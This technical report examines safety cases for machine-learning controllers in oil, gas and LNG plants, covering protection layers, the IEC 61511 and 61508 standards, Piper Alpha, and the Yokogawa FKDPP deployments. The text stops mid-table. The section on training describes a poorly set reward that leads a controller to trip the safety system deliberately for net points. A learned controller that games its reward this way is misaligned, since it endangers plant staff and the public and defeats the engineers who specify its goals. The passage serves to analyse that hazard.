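# Safety cases for machine learning controllers in oil, gas and LNG operations

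## Plant control, protection layers and safety cases

Oil, gas and liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants hold large amounts of flammable fluid under pressure. Computers have controlled them from minute to minute for decades, mostly using rules that engineers wrote. Some operators now add learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or from trial and error. A learned controller is a learned component that changes valve positions or setpoints (the target values for level, flow, pressure or temperature) in a running plant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Anyone who writes or judges a safety case for a learned controller needs to know how a plant's existing protection works and what training a model involves.

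### One vessel and its layers

Natural gas often comes out of the ground mixed with carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide. In a common treatment, the gas rises through a tall vessel while a liquid solvent runs down and absorbs both contaminants. Clean gas leaves at the top. The solvent collects at the bottom and flows through a valve into a second vessel at much lower pressure. For example, the first vessel might run at 70 bar and the second might have a design pressure of 10 bar.

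The pool of solvent at the bottom also seals the outlet pipe against the high-pressure gas. If the pool drains away, gas at 70 bar rushes through the valve into equipment that cannot hold it, and the second vessel may burst. Engineers call this gas blow-by.

The first safeguard is ordinary control. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and opens or closes the valve slightly to correct the difference. This loop is part of the basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps the plant at its operating targets. If the level falls anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator can close the valve by hand. If that fails too, the safety instrumented system (SIS) acts automatically. It has its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve, which closes on low level. The next safeguard is a relief valve on the second vessel, which opens when the pressure gets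 too high and sends the gas to a flare. The last is emergency response, which consists of gas detection, firewater, evacuation and, for a large release, warnings to the neighbours.

Each of these can count as a protection layer. *Functional Safety* (2003), the first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's process plant safety standard, IEC 61511-1, defines a protection layer as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". The word "independent" is important here.

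### Why control and protection stay apart

A single sensor fault can cause an emergency and disable two of the defences against it. Suppose the level sensor sticks and keeps reporting a full vessel while the liquid falls. The controller responds correctly to the false reading and opens the valve wider. An alarm on the same sensor does not sound, and if the SIS also uses that sensor, the shutdown valve stays open.

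Suppose, for illustration, that the level control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, the operator misses one alarm in 10, the SIS fails one time in 200 and the relief valve fails one time in 100. If these failures are all independent, the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ times a year, or once in two million years. If half of the control failures are sensor failures and the alarm uses the same sensor, the vessel bursts about five and a half times as often, even though each device is as reliable as before. If the SIS uses that sensor too, the vessel bursts about a thousand times as often as in the independent case, or once in 2,000 years.

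IEC gives the same reasoning in its 2003 edition, where it says that the failure of a shared component immediately creates an emergency to which the SIS may be unable to respond. IEC therefore rules out sharing a device whose failure would have this effect, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Separate devices can still fail together, as when dirt that plugs the relief valve also plugs the SIS sensors. Programming access matters as well as wiring, since someone who edits ordinary control software should not be able to disable a safety function.

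The same edition limits how much engineers may rely on a BPCS. Unless they build it to the safety standard, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour (about once in 11 years) or claim that it cuts a risk by a factor of 10 or more. These limits matter for a learned controller that moves the solvent valve, because it is part of the BPCS layer and may itself start the accident that the other layers have to stop.

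### How good a safety function has to be

A safety instrumented function (SIF) is one protective action of the SIS, here closing the shutdown valve when the level is low. It includes the sensor, the logic and the valve. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) show a typical SIF for a pressure vessel: two pressure measurements feed a programmable safety controller, which uses an "if, then do" rule to close a shutdown valve.

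A demand is an event that requires the function to act. Years may pass between demands, and until the next one a shutdown valve that has seized open looks the same as a working one. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure and look for it with a proof test, a periodic trial of the function. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance, averaged over time, that the function fails when a demand occurs. A function that is out of action for about 44 hours a year on average, without anyone knowing, has a PFD of 0.005. Its risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the PFD, is 200.

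IEC sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions with infrequent demands the bands are:

| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

SIL 4 is rare in process plants, and IEC prefers changing the process design or adding protection layers. If demands come more than about once a year, the PFD is normally the wrong measure, and the 2003 edition uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

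A PFD calculation covers only part of what can go wrong. Wear and corrosion cause random hardware failures, which past failure rates predict fairly well. Systematic failures come from mistakes, for example in the specification or the software, and the IEC holds that statistics cannot quantify them. A valve with an excellent PFD still does the wrong thing if the logic controlling it is wrong. Errors in a trained model look much more like systematic failures than random ones.

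Speed matters too. The process safety time runs from the start of a dangerous deviation to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes, and detection and action together have to fit inside it. Suppose the vessel normally holds 20 cubic metres of solvent above the outlet, the alarm sounds at 12 and the SIS acts at 3. With a net loss of 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the alarm comes after 16 minutes and the operator has another 18 before the SIS acts. If the valve swings wide open and the loss is 4 cubic metres a minute, the operator has two and a quarter minutes. The alarm and the operator are the same in both cases, but in the second it would be hard to defend counting them as a layer at all. (The one-in-10 figure above assumed the slow case.)

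### The lifecycle in IEC 61511

A well-built safety function can still guard against the wrong hazard or fall into disrepair after start-up, so IEC 61511 covers the whole life of the SIS. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), which combines the 2016 second edition with a later amendment, treats this lifecycle and the SIL as the standard's two fundamental concepts.

The work starts with a hazard and risk assessment. For the solvent vessel, a team would identify gas blow-by, list its causes, estimate how often they occur and how bad the result would be, and decide how much risk reduction the plant needs. It then allocates that reduction among the layers, and the share that falls to the SIS determines the SIL. The safety requirements specification then defines the safe state, the trip point, the response time, the proof test interval, the expected rate of demands and the exact relationship between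 inputs and outputs. Engineers design the SIS to meet this specification, install it and validate that it does. Operation and maintenance follow, with proof tests at the specified interval. Any modification sends the work back to an earlier phase. The last phase is decommissioning, when someone has to make sure that the functions still in service remain adequate.

A team that includes a senior person from outside the design project must carry out at least one functional safety assessment before the hazards are present. Once the plant is running, its owner has to compare actual demand rates and failure rates with those assumed in the design. This comparison becomes important when a new controller changes how often the safety system has to act.

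IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of a general standard, IEC 61508. Manufacturers who develop new safety devices follow IEC 61508, and the people who combine those devices into a plant's safety instrumented system, or use that system, follow IEC 61511. IEC 61511 also covers programs in restricted languages, such as ladder diagrams, that engineers assemble from predefined blocks. Programs in general-purpose languages such as C or Java fall under IEC 61508. Both standards assume that somebody specified the logic in advance, and how far they can accommodate a trained model is disputed.

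### Safety cases and Piper Alpha

The safety case addresses whether the plant as a whole is safe, which compliance with a standard for the SIS does not establish. MOD's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry from the UK Ministry of Defence, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given operating environment. A case for a controller on one vessel therefore does not carry over to a similar vessel elsewhere unless someone argues that it does.

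*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Piper Alpha led to the introduction of safety cases in the North Sea.

The Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988 killed 167 men. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) recounts that one of the platform's two condensate pumps stopped that evening, and the night crew apparently tried to start the other. They did not know that its relief valve had been removed for maintenance and replaced with a blank cover that nobody had leak-tested. The permit for that job was in a different office, where staff filed permits by trade rather than by location. The most likely cause of the first explosion was a leak of as little as 30 kilograms. The platform's other defences then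 failed. The explosion wrecked the control room. The firewater pumps were set to manual start to protect divers, and nobody could reach them through the smoke. Evacuation depended on helicopters, but smoke covered the helideck within about a minute.

Two parts of this history matter for any later change to a plant. Piper Alpha was designed for oil. Occidental, the operator, later added gas treatment but never properly revisited the safety design, which treated fire as the worst case and did not account for explosions. The regulations of the day were also prescriptive, so practices outside the rules went unexamined.

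Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the government accepted his report, with its 106 recommendations, on the day it came out. Each operator would have to submit a safety case covering its safety management system, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge, evacuation and rescue. New installations could not start up until the regulator had accepted the case. New regulations would mostly set goals and leave the means to the operator. According to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the first Safety Case Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators finished implementing the regime in November 1995, as Baily reported in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996).

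The substantive change was in the burden on the operator. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's offshore division, contrasted the new cases with the reports that onshore plants already filed. An onshore report only had to give information, whereas an offshore case had to demonstrate that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. An operator could decline a safety measure whose cost was badly out of proportion to the risk, but it had to prove this itself. It also had to keep the case up to date with what actually happened on the installation.

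*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) include computer programmes among an installation's safety-critical elements if their failure could cause a major accident or contribute substantially to one. The regulations apply only offshore, so they do not cover an LNG plant on land. Safety cases have uses beyond these regulations, though, and Myklebust and colleagues recommend one for AI components, partly because they consider IEC 61508 somewhat outdated.

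### How a trained model gets its behaviour

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To fit a model, engineers collect past plant records, such as the flows, temperatures and levels at each minute and the level ten minutes later. The training program feeds in one set of readings x, compares the model's prediction f(x) with the value y that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the average of (y − f(x))² is small. Engineers keep some records out of training, using one part to choose between versions of the model and another for a final test. If y is the valve position that an operator chose, the same procedure produces a controller that imitates operators.

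In reinforcement learning, the program learns from a number called the reward instead of a column of right answers. It receives a reward after each action, usually in a simulator, and training shifts the parameters so that actions with high total reward become more likely. That total is usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward for the solvent vessel might add points for clean gas and subtract them for energy use and low liquid level. Much of the appeal of this training is that it can find ways of running the vessel that no operator has tried, but for the same reason the plant's operating history provides little evidence of whether they are safe.

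Engineers can specify a conventional trip in a sentence, such as "close the valve if the level is below 15 per cent", and check the finished logic against it. A trained model has no such sentence to check against. Engineers choose the data or the reward, and training produces the behaviour, which Myklebust and colleagues call "indirect implementation of specification". Past data cover only situations that occurred, and because operators keep the vessel well away from low level, the most dangerous conditions have the fewest records. The final test has the same gap because its records come from the same history.

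A reward leaves a different gap, because it scores outcomes without specifying the correct action in each situation, and the scores can favour behaviour that nobody wanted. Suppose that running with a low level earns one extra point an hour and tripping the SIS loses 100 points. A controller that causes a trip every 200 hours gains a net 100 points per trip, so training will favour it over one that never trips the SIS. Raising the penalty removes this fault, but nobody has a list of the other faults in the reward.

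Engineers can still specify some requirements completely. For example, a simple program can check every output against the requirement "the valve never opens beyond 60 per cent", regardless of how the model produced that output. This requirement does not specify what the controller should do between 0 and 60 per cent.

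## Where machine learning is used and what it may control

A safety case for a learned component starts from what the component does and how much authority it has, meaning what it may do by itself. The same trained model can be given very different levels of authority. For example, a model that predicts the solvent level ten minutes ahead might only display its prediction to an operator, or it might use the prediction to move a valve automatically.

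### Four kinds of authority

| Authority | At the solvent vessel, the component... | Between a wrong output and the process |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | suggests a level or valve position | An operator, who can ignore it |
| Change setpoints | gives the level controller a new target | The ordinary control loop and any limits on the target |
| Move valves | sets the position of the solvent valve | Only limits on the valve position, if there are any |
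| Trip | closes the shutdown valve | Nothing |

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, sorts its AI products into the first three rows. The AI proposes target values to operators, enters them itself, or sets the valve position.

Setpoint authority looks mild because a conventional controller still does the moving, but that controller will pursue a bad target as faithfully as a good one. Take the vessel with 20 cubic metres of solvent above the outlet and a safety trip at 3. If a model sets the target to 2, the level loop works exactly as designed and drains the vessel until the SIS acts. What the loop does provide is time. If its tuning keeps the net loss to 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the trip comes after 34 minutes. A model that can throw the valve wide open, at 4 cubic metres a minute, gets there in four and a quarter. (These figures are illustrative.)

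A learned component with the authority to trip a plant can trip it needlessly or fail to trip it when it should. A needless trip interrupts production and adds a shutdown and restart, which have their own hazards. A missed trip matters most if the learned component has replaced a conventional one, and much less if it can only add trips to the existing ones. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar use outside process plants, on refuse lorries where AI blocks the bin lift while a worker is in the danger zone.

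Some components have more authority than their label suggests. A soft sensor is a model that uses temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate something the plant does not measure continuously, such as product purity. The estimate is advisory when it is only shown on a display, but once a control loop uses it as its measurement, an error in the estimate moves a valve. Chambers and colleagues also list models that reset fill-level limits while a process runs. Such a model may weaken the safeguard that was meant to contain it.

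### Model predictive control is something else

Computers were changing setpoints in plants long before reinforcement learning was introduced. Most loops use PID control, which calculates a correction from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Many plants also run model predictive control (MPC), the best-known form of advanced process control, in a layer above these loops.

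MPC contains an explicit model of the process. For the solvent vessel, the model could be as simple as "next level = present level + (inflow − outflow) × time step". At each step the program searches for the sequence of moves u₁, u₂, ... that minimises something like

Σ(yₖ − y*)² + λΣ(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)²

where yₖ is the predicted level, y* is the target and λ sets the penalty for abrupt moves. The search also obeys constraints, for example that the predicted level stays above 12 cubic metres. The program makes the first move, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again.

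An engineer can read that model, compare each prediction with the level that followed, and see the constraint written out. The constraint applies to the predicted level, so the real level in the vessel can still violate it if the model is wrong, but the prediction error gives some warning.

Machine learning can either supply the process model in this arrangement or replace the controller. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023) distinguish these two uses in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*. If machine learning supplies the model, the optimiser and the written constraints remain. However, the optimiser searches for the operating point with the best predicted result, and the model may be wrong at that point. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) examines data-driven models that fail in real-time optimisation, using a vinyl acetate process as its case.

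If machine learning replaces the controller, a trained policy (a rule that maps readings to actions) produces each move, with no optimisation while the plant runs. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) gives two reasons for doing this. The policy covers every state instead of one planned sequence of moves, and optimisation problems that account for random disturbances often become too large to solve in time. However, a policy need not predict anything that an engineer could check against the next reading.

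### How FKDPP learns a policy

The best-documented learned controllers in this industry use Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018 from a method for training robots. FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning that trains on a simulated plant. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa explains that engineers set boundaries for the process and that the program accumulates penalties as it moves away from the desired outcome. The magazine puts the number of learning trials at just 30.

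Each part of the name describes a way of keeping that number small. Dynamic policy programming gives every action a in every state s a score Ψ(s, a), and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(ηΨ(s, a)), where η sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the update is

new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) − M(s) + r + γM(s′)

Here M is the average score in a state, weighted by the current probabilities, and γ discounts the future as before. Suppose that opening the valve slightly earns 1, holding it earns 0, all scores start at 0, η is 1 and later rewards are ignored. The program then opens the valve with probability 0.73 after one round of updates and 0.88 after two. The preference builds up gradually, so one misleading result does not overturn the policy.

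"Factorial" refers to splitting up the actions. Ten valves that can each open a little, close a little or stay put have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint moves, but scoring each valve's moves separately requires only 30 scores.

A kernel measures how similar two states are. The program uses it to score an action in a new state from that action's scores in similar training states. With a common choice of kernel, the similarity falls to almost zero far from the training data, so every action scores about the same and the policy has no basis for preferring one. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but the definition does not specify the extent, which an assessor would want to know.

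The early evidence came from simulation. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a closely related algorithm on a commercial plant simulator, where it learned a stable policy that raised production and performed comparably to a leading model-based controller. The attraction is therefore control where building or maintaining a good process model has proved too hard, and not obviously better control where one already exists.

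Zhu and colleagues stress that the algorithm had no knowledge of the process model, but it practised on a simulator, which is itself a process model. Gopalakrishnan told Chemical Processing that FKDPP does not depend too heavily on simulator accuracy and can draw on the plant's history, but Yokogawa trained the controllers for both of its best-known deployments on simulators. If the simulated valve closes faster than the real one, the policy learns to rely on the faster speed, and the finished policy contains no explicit record of that assumption.

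### A butadiene column, 2022

The first of those deployments was at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The column uses waste heat, and rain or snow can disrupt its operation. PID and advanced process control had both failed to automate two of its valves, so operators set them by hand. Gopalakrishnan recalls that they did this every 10 to 15 minutes.

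Yokogawa and JSR spent 18 months on the project. They built a simulator from the plant's design information, trained the policy on it and compared its choices with past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They then ran the policy on live data and checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at this stage typed the policy's valve positions into the control system themselves, so it had advisory authority before it could move the valves directly.

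From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller moved the two valves directly for 35 days (840 hours). The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. They reported that operation was stable and the product met its specification. A run of that length can provide little evidence about rare failures. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. It reported 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control and no problems through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C.

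The later interviews with plant staff are more useful to an assessor than the announcements. One manager was not worried, because the plant had safety instrumentation and staff could stop the AI and return to normal operation. But during the 35 days, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators are a slower safeguard if they need permission to disconnect a controller. In normal operation, a person had also had to adjust these valves constantly, so the fallback depends on people who now rarely practise.

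The accounts also differ on which model was running. In 2023 Yokogawa said one benefit was that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later account, Yokogawa modified the model using data from the first run, and the new version began operating in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the year of operation is evidence about the second version, and the 35 days are evidence about a controller the plant no longer uses.

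### Fadhili, 2025

The second deployment is much closer to the solvent vessel because it runs the same treatment, acid gas removal, with an amine solution as the solvent. On 29 October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had commissioned several FKDPP agents for this task at state oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Each agent is a trained policy that handles its own part of the job. LNG plants also need acid gas removal, because carbon dioxide would freeze in the liquefaction equipment.

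Such a unit also has a second column, where steam heats the used amine and drives off the acid gases before pumps return the amine to the absorber. The two columns affect each other. If one agent cuts the steam, the amine returns with more acid gas still in it, and more amine may have to circulate to treat the same gas. Yokogawa calls the agents "coordinated" but does not explain how they coordinate.

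Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and evaluated their "reliability and validity". It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled the core process. It connected them to its CENTUM VP control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply. According to Automation World's *Yokogawa Implements Multiple AI Agents at Gas Plant for Autonomous Control*, the agents took over areas that operators had run by hand because they were hard to automate with conventional methods.

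In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by around 5 per cent. The process was also steadier and needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

These efficiency figures come from the companies and are weak evidence about safety. Higher efficiency could even mean lower safety, because plants often save energy by running closer to a limit. Using less amine or steam can leave less margin before hydrogen sulphide passes into the treated gas. Nothing published shows that this happened at Fadhili, and a steadier process would also make some accidents less likely.

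Yokogawa's published account of safety describes only the procedure, which began with a simulator and moved on to evaluation and then integration. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that engineers tested the agents against a wide range of simulated disturbances and left the interlocks intact, but it gives no test results and does not make clear where these details come from. The announcement does not include a hazard analysis, a list of the valves or setpoints that the agents control, the limits on their outputs, or what happens when an agent fails. It is also unclear how much authority the agents have. "Directly and autonomously control" suggests that they move valves, but it could also describe control of a mixture of valves and setpoints. The most informative figure would be how often the unit's SIS had to act before and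 after the agents took over. Aramco may well have all of this information, but it is not available to outsiders who want to cite Fadhili as a precedent.

### From special project to standard function

Gopalakrishnan described the 2025 version of the product as a small separate application that exchanges data with the control system over OPC, a common industrial data link. He estimated that a typical implementation takes one to two years. The arrangement changed on 19 November 2026, when Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM with built-in AI functions, according to its Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

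Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary that no person checked before publication, reports that the AI control block runs inside the field control station. This computer also runs the ordinary PID loops. If the summary is correct, the new design removes the risk of losing the data link, but a fault in the station could stop the learned controller and its conventional fallback together. A safety case written for the separate application would need revising on this point even if the trained policy were identical.

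Published work on machine learning in refineries often concerns setpoints or planning. A table in Refining India (2026) proposes deep reinforcement learning for crude oil distillation, where it would learn "golden setpoints" that balance yield, energy use and corrosion risk as the crude changes. The table does not show that any refinery has given the method control. Patel and Winter, in *Plant Wide Steady State Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method at Aramco to a refinery's pool of distillate and fuel oil, but offline, so their program did not control the running plant.

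### The HSE survey

Companies choose which deployments to announce, so press releases are a poor guide to how common learned controllers are. HSE tried a broader count, which Chambers and colleagues presented at the Hazards 35 conference in November 2025. The team asked HSE staff for examples and ran an anonymous online survey, mainly through LinkedIn, from August to November 2024. They discarded 47 of the 294 entries as duplicates, wish lists or otherwise invalid. The remaining 247 use cases came from 14 sectors, and the survey supplied 150 of them.

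A program then sorted the free-text descriptions into categories. It converted each one into a list of numbers and chose the category with the closest description, or "Other" if none was close enough. It was right for 84 per cent of a sample of 100, plus or minus 7 percentage points.

Health and safety management, which includes drafting risk assessments, accounted for 25.9 per cent of the cases. Control of plant or equipment made up 21.0 per cent (about 52 cases), occupational monitoring 16.2 per cent and maintenance 3.6 per cent. The remaining 82 cases, a third of the total, were classed as "Other".

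The 21 per cent includes autonomous vehicles, warehouse robots and drones, so it is not the share of AI that controls industrial processes. Construction, logistics and manufacturing dominate the category. Some of the sorting also looks doubtful. Chambers and colleagues count drone inspection as maintenance, but in their finer classification drone inspections alone make up 6.1 per cent of cases, more than the entire maintenance category. The program probably filed many of them elsewhere, perhaps under control.

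Chambers and colleagues warn that the respondents selected themselves and that the sample does not represent the regulated industries. The survey still shows that the regulator has found AI in control roles, as well as a great deal of AI that only writes documents. In most categories, 6 to 11 per cent of answers about the type of technology were "don't know". Chambers and colleagues suspect that many purchasers buy AI-enabled products without a clear idea of what technology they contain. Such a buyer could install a learned component without knowing that it had any control authority to assess.

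## What the functional safety standards allow

The same trained model can face almost no software rules or very strict ones, depending on how the plant uses it. Suppose a neural network predicts the level in the solvent vessel. If the prediction goes to the level controller, IEC 61511 leaves the network's development largely to the supplier. If the prediction determines when the shutdown valve closes, the supplier has to satisfy IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard.

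### Finding the rules that apply

An assessor can classify most components by asking whether every safety function would still work if the component produced its worst possible output, and whether any safety calculation depends on the component being correct.

| Position | Example at the solvent vessel | Rules for the component |
|---|---|---|
| In the BPCS | A trained policy moves the solvent valve | Separation from the SIS, and little credit for reducing risk |
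| Beside the SIS | A model warns that the shutdown valve is getting sticky | Depends on whether the SIL calculation counts on the warning |
| Inside a SIF | A network decides when to close the shutdown valve | IEC 61511 for the function, IEC 61508 for the trained software |

A component can be part of a SIF even if it runs on a separate computer from the SIS. Suppose a soft sensor on a separate server estimates the solvent level, and the SIS trips on that estimate. A SIF includes its sensor, so the soft sensor is part of the SIF regardless of how the supplier labels it.

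Components that work alongside the SIS are the hardest to classify. If the sticky-valve warning only leads to an earlier repair and the plant keeps its proof tests unchanged, a missed warning leaves the plant no worse off than before. But if engineers use the warnings to justify a lower PFD or a longer test interval, the model becomes part of the evidence for the SIL.

Changing the programming language would do little to make a trained model easier to use inside a SIF. Nearly all trained models run in general-purpose code, which falls under IEC 61508. An engineer could rebuild a small network from a safety controller's predefined blocks and stay within IEC 61511, but the safety requirements specification must still define the exact relationship between inputs and outputs.

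Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) reported in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* that nobody had yet written standards or guidelines for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry. They work at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, and wrote the report for Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator. DNV has a general recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671.

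### Control software and safety software

The standards treat control software lightly because, as Markussen and colleagues explain, approval of an oil and gas plant assumes that control functions will fail from time to time and that independent barriers will contain the result. Suppliers of ordinary control functions may therefore choose their own processor cards, operating systems, communication protocols and, beyond testing, development methods. In return, the plant can claim only the modest reliability that IEC 61511 allows a BPCS.

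This arrangement works as long as something independent can detect every dangerous state that the controller might create. Gas blow-by meets this condition because a low liquid level always precedes it, the SIS measures that level with its own sensor, and the shutdown valve closes regardless of what the learned controller is doing. Some operations have no such measurement, so a person has to notice that something is wrong. In others, such as keeping a floating drilling rig in position, stopping is itself dangerous.

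Where no independent barrier is good enough, the control function itself has to be highly reliable, as in aircraft, railways and cars. Markussen and colleagues call this by far the most demanding strategy and note that few Norwegian companies have experience of it. They also see the petroleum industry gradually moving towards it as automation increases. The light rules for a BPCS no longer apply to a learned controller used in this way, even if the project documents still describe it as part of the BPCS.

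Safety software gets the opposite treatment, partly because nobody knows how to calculate its probability of failure. A software fault is present from the first day or from a later modification, and it stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. Calculating the probability would require the number of such faults and the chance of encountering the inputs that trigger them, and Markussen and colleagues know of no agreed method for finding either.

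Testing every combination of sensor readings is not feasible. For example, if ten sensors can each give 100 distinguishable readings, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years. That count does not include the order in which readings arrive, which often matters too.

The standards avoid the problem by controlling how people develop the software. If a team follows strict enough methods, it can treat dangerous software failures as negligible compared with random hardware failures when it calculates the SIL. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification can be criticized, but they find that safety standards across industries do the same because nothing better is available.

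Designers cannot simply assign a trained model the zero failure probability that conventional software gets in a PFD calculation. In an illustrative example, a SIF on the solvent vessel has a PFD of 0.001 for the sensor, 0.0001 for the controller hardware and 0.0039 for the valve. With nothing added for software, the total is 0.005, which is within SIL 2. If a network replaces the conventional trip logic and misses one low-level event in 100, the total rises to about 0.015 and the function drops to SIL 1. The designer would have to measure that miss rate or justify leaving it out, and the usual justification depends on development methods that were not used to build the network.

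Those methods become stricter as the SIL rises. According to the 61508 Association's *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES* (2023), a British industry group's guide for assessors, software requirements must be complete, unambiguous and testable at every SIL. Carefully structured prose may be enough at SIL 1 and 2, while SIL 4 calls for formal methods, meaning mathematical specification. At SIL 2 an independent person may be enough to assess the software, but new technology, complexity and a lack of experience with similar designs are all reasons to use an independent department.

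According to Lundteigen's textbook chapter *Functional Safety* (2026), the safety manual for one widely used ABB controller forbids loops in safety programs written in structured text. This restricts how a neural network can run on the controller, because a network's calculation normally loops over thousands of weights.

### Do the standards exclude AI?

Many people in the field believe that the functional safety standards forbid AI. *Incorporating artificial intelligence (AI) in Safety-critical systems for CO2 capture*, a research plan from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), states that IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 "explicitly exclude the use of AI". *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability and Safety of Critical Infrastructures* (2022) describes AI as "previously forbidden" in these standards. Lundteigen, an NTNU professor who helps to maintain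 IEC 61511, writes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 "does not permit" AI.

The text of IEC 61508-3 is narrower than this, with an entry called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of software architecture techniques. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard takes no position on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at SIL 2, 3 or 4.

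Developers may still use a technique graded "not recommended". The 61508 Association says that anyone who chooses a level of reviewer independence with the same grade should give their reasons. The association also lets developers substitute other techniques that meet the spirit of the standard and that the assessor finds suitable.

The entry also covers less than its name suggests. It is listed among methods that running software uses to recover from faults, such as retrying an operation or falling back to a reduced service. The table has no row for a neural network that decides when to close a valve. The blog post also quotes a favourable passage from another part of the standard, IEC 61508-7, which states that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

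The bigger obstacle is the rest of IEC 61508-3, which applies to all safety software. Lundteigen picks out four properties that the standard expects and that a trained model struggles to show:

- **A correct specification.** The training data specify the behaviour only implicitly.
- **Freedom from design faults.** Nobody can review a trained model line by line as they would conventional code.
- **Simplicity.** The standard restricts safety software so that engineers can understand and fully verify it, and trained models are not very transparent.
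- **Predictable behaviour.** A model may get worse over time, or respond unexpectedly where its training data were incomplete.

IEC 61508 advises against one narrow use of AI above SIL 1, and its general requirements are very hard for most trained models to meet. *Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, from the French industrial risk institute INERIS, calls the standard "not suitable" for complex machine learning algorithms, which is more careful than saying it bans them. The difference matters to applicants because a supplier with a very simple model might still be able to meet the requirements.

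The claim of an explicit exclusion is weaker still for IEC 61511, because NTNU cites no clause for it. An assessor who meets the claim should ask which clause supports it. The answer rarely matters in practice, since the software of nearly all trained models falls under IEC 61508 anyway.

Annex G of IEC 61508-3 covers software that engineers configure with application data. The 61508 Association refers developers of "data-driven projects" to this annex, which could wrongly suggest that it covers machine learning. In the draft third edition of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the annex is titled "Guidance for systems configured by application data".

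### ISO/IEC TR 5469

The most detailed official attempt to fill the gap is *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, usually called TR 5469, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published on 8 January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it without changes. As a technical report (TR), it sets no requirements, but Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to start asking for compliance with such documents. They add that the convenor of the group that produced TR 5469 came from NVIDIA, whose chips run many trained models.

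TR 5469 classifies each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes how the AI is connected to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the solvent vessel |
|---|---|---|
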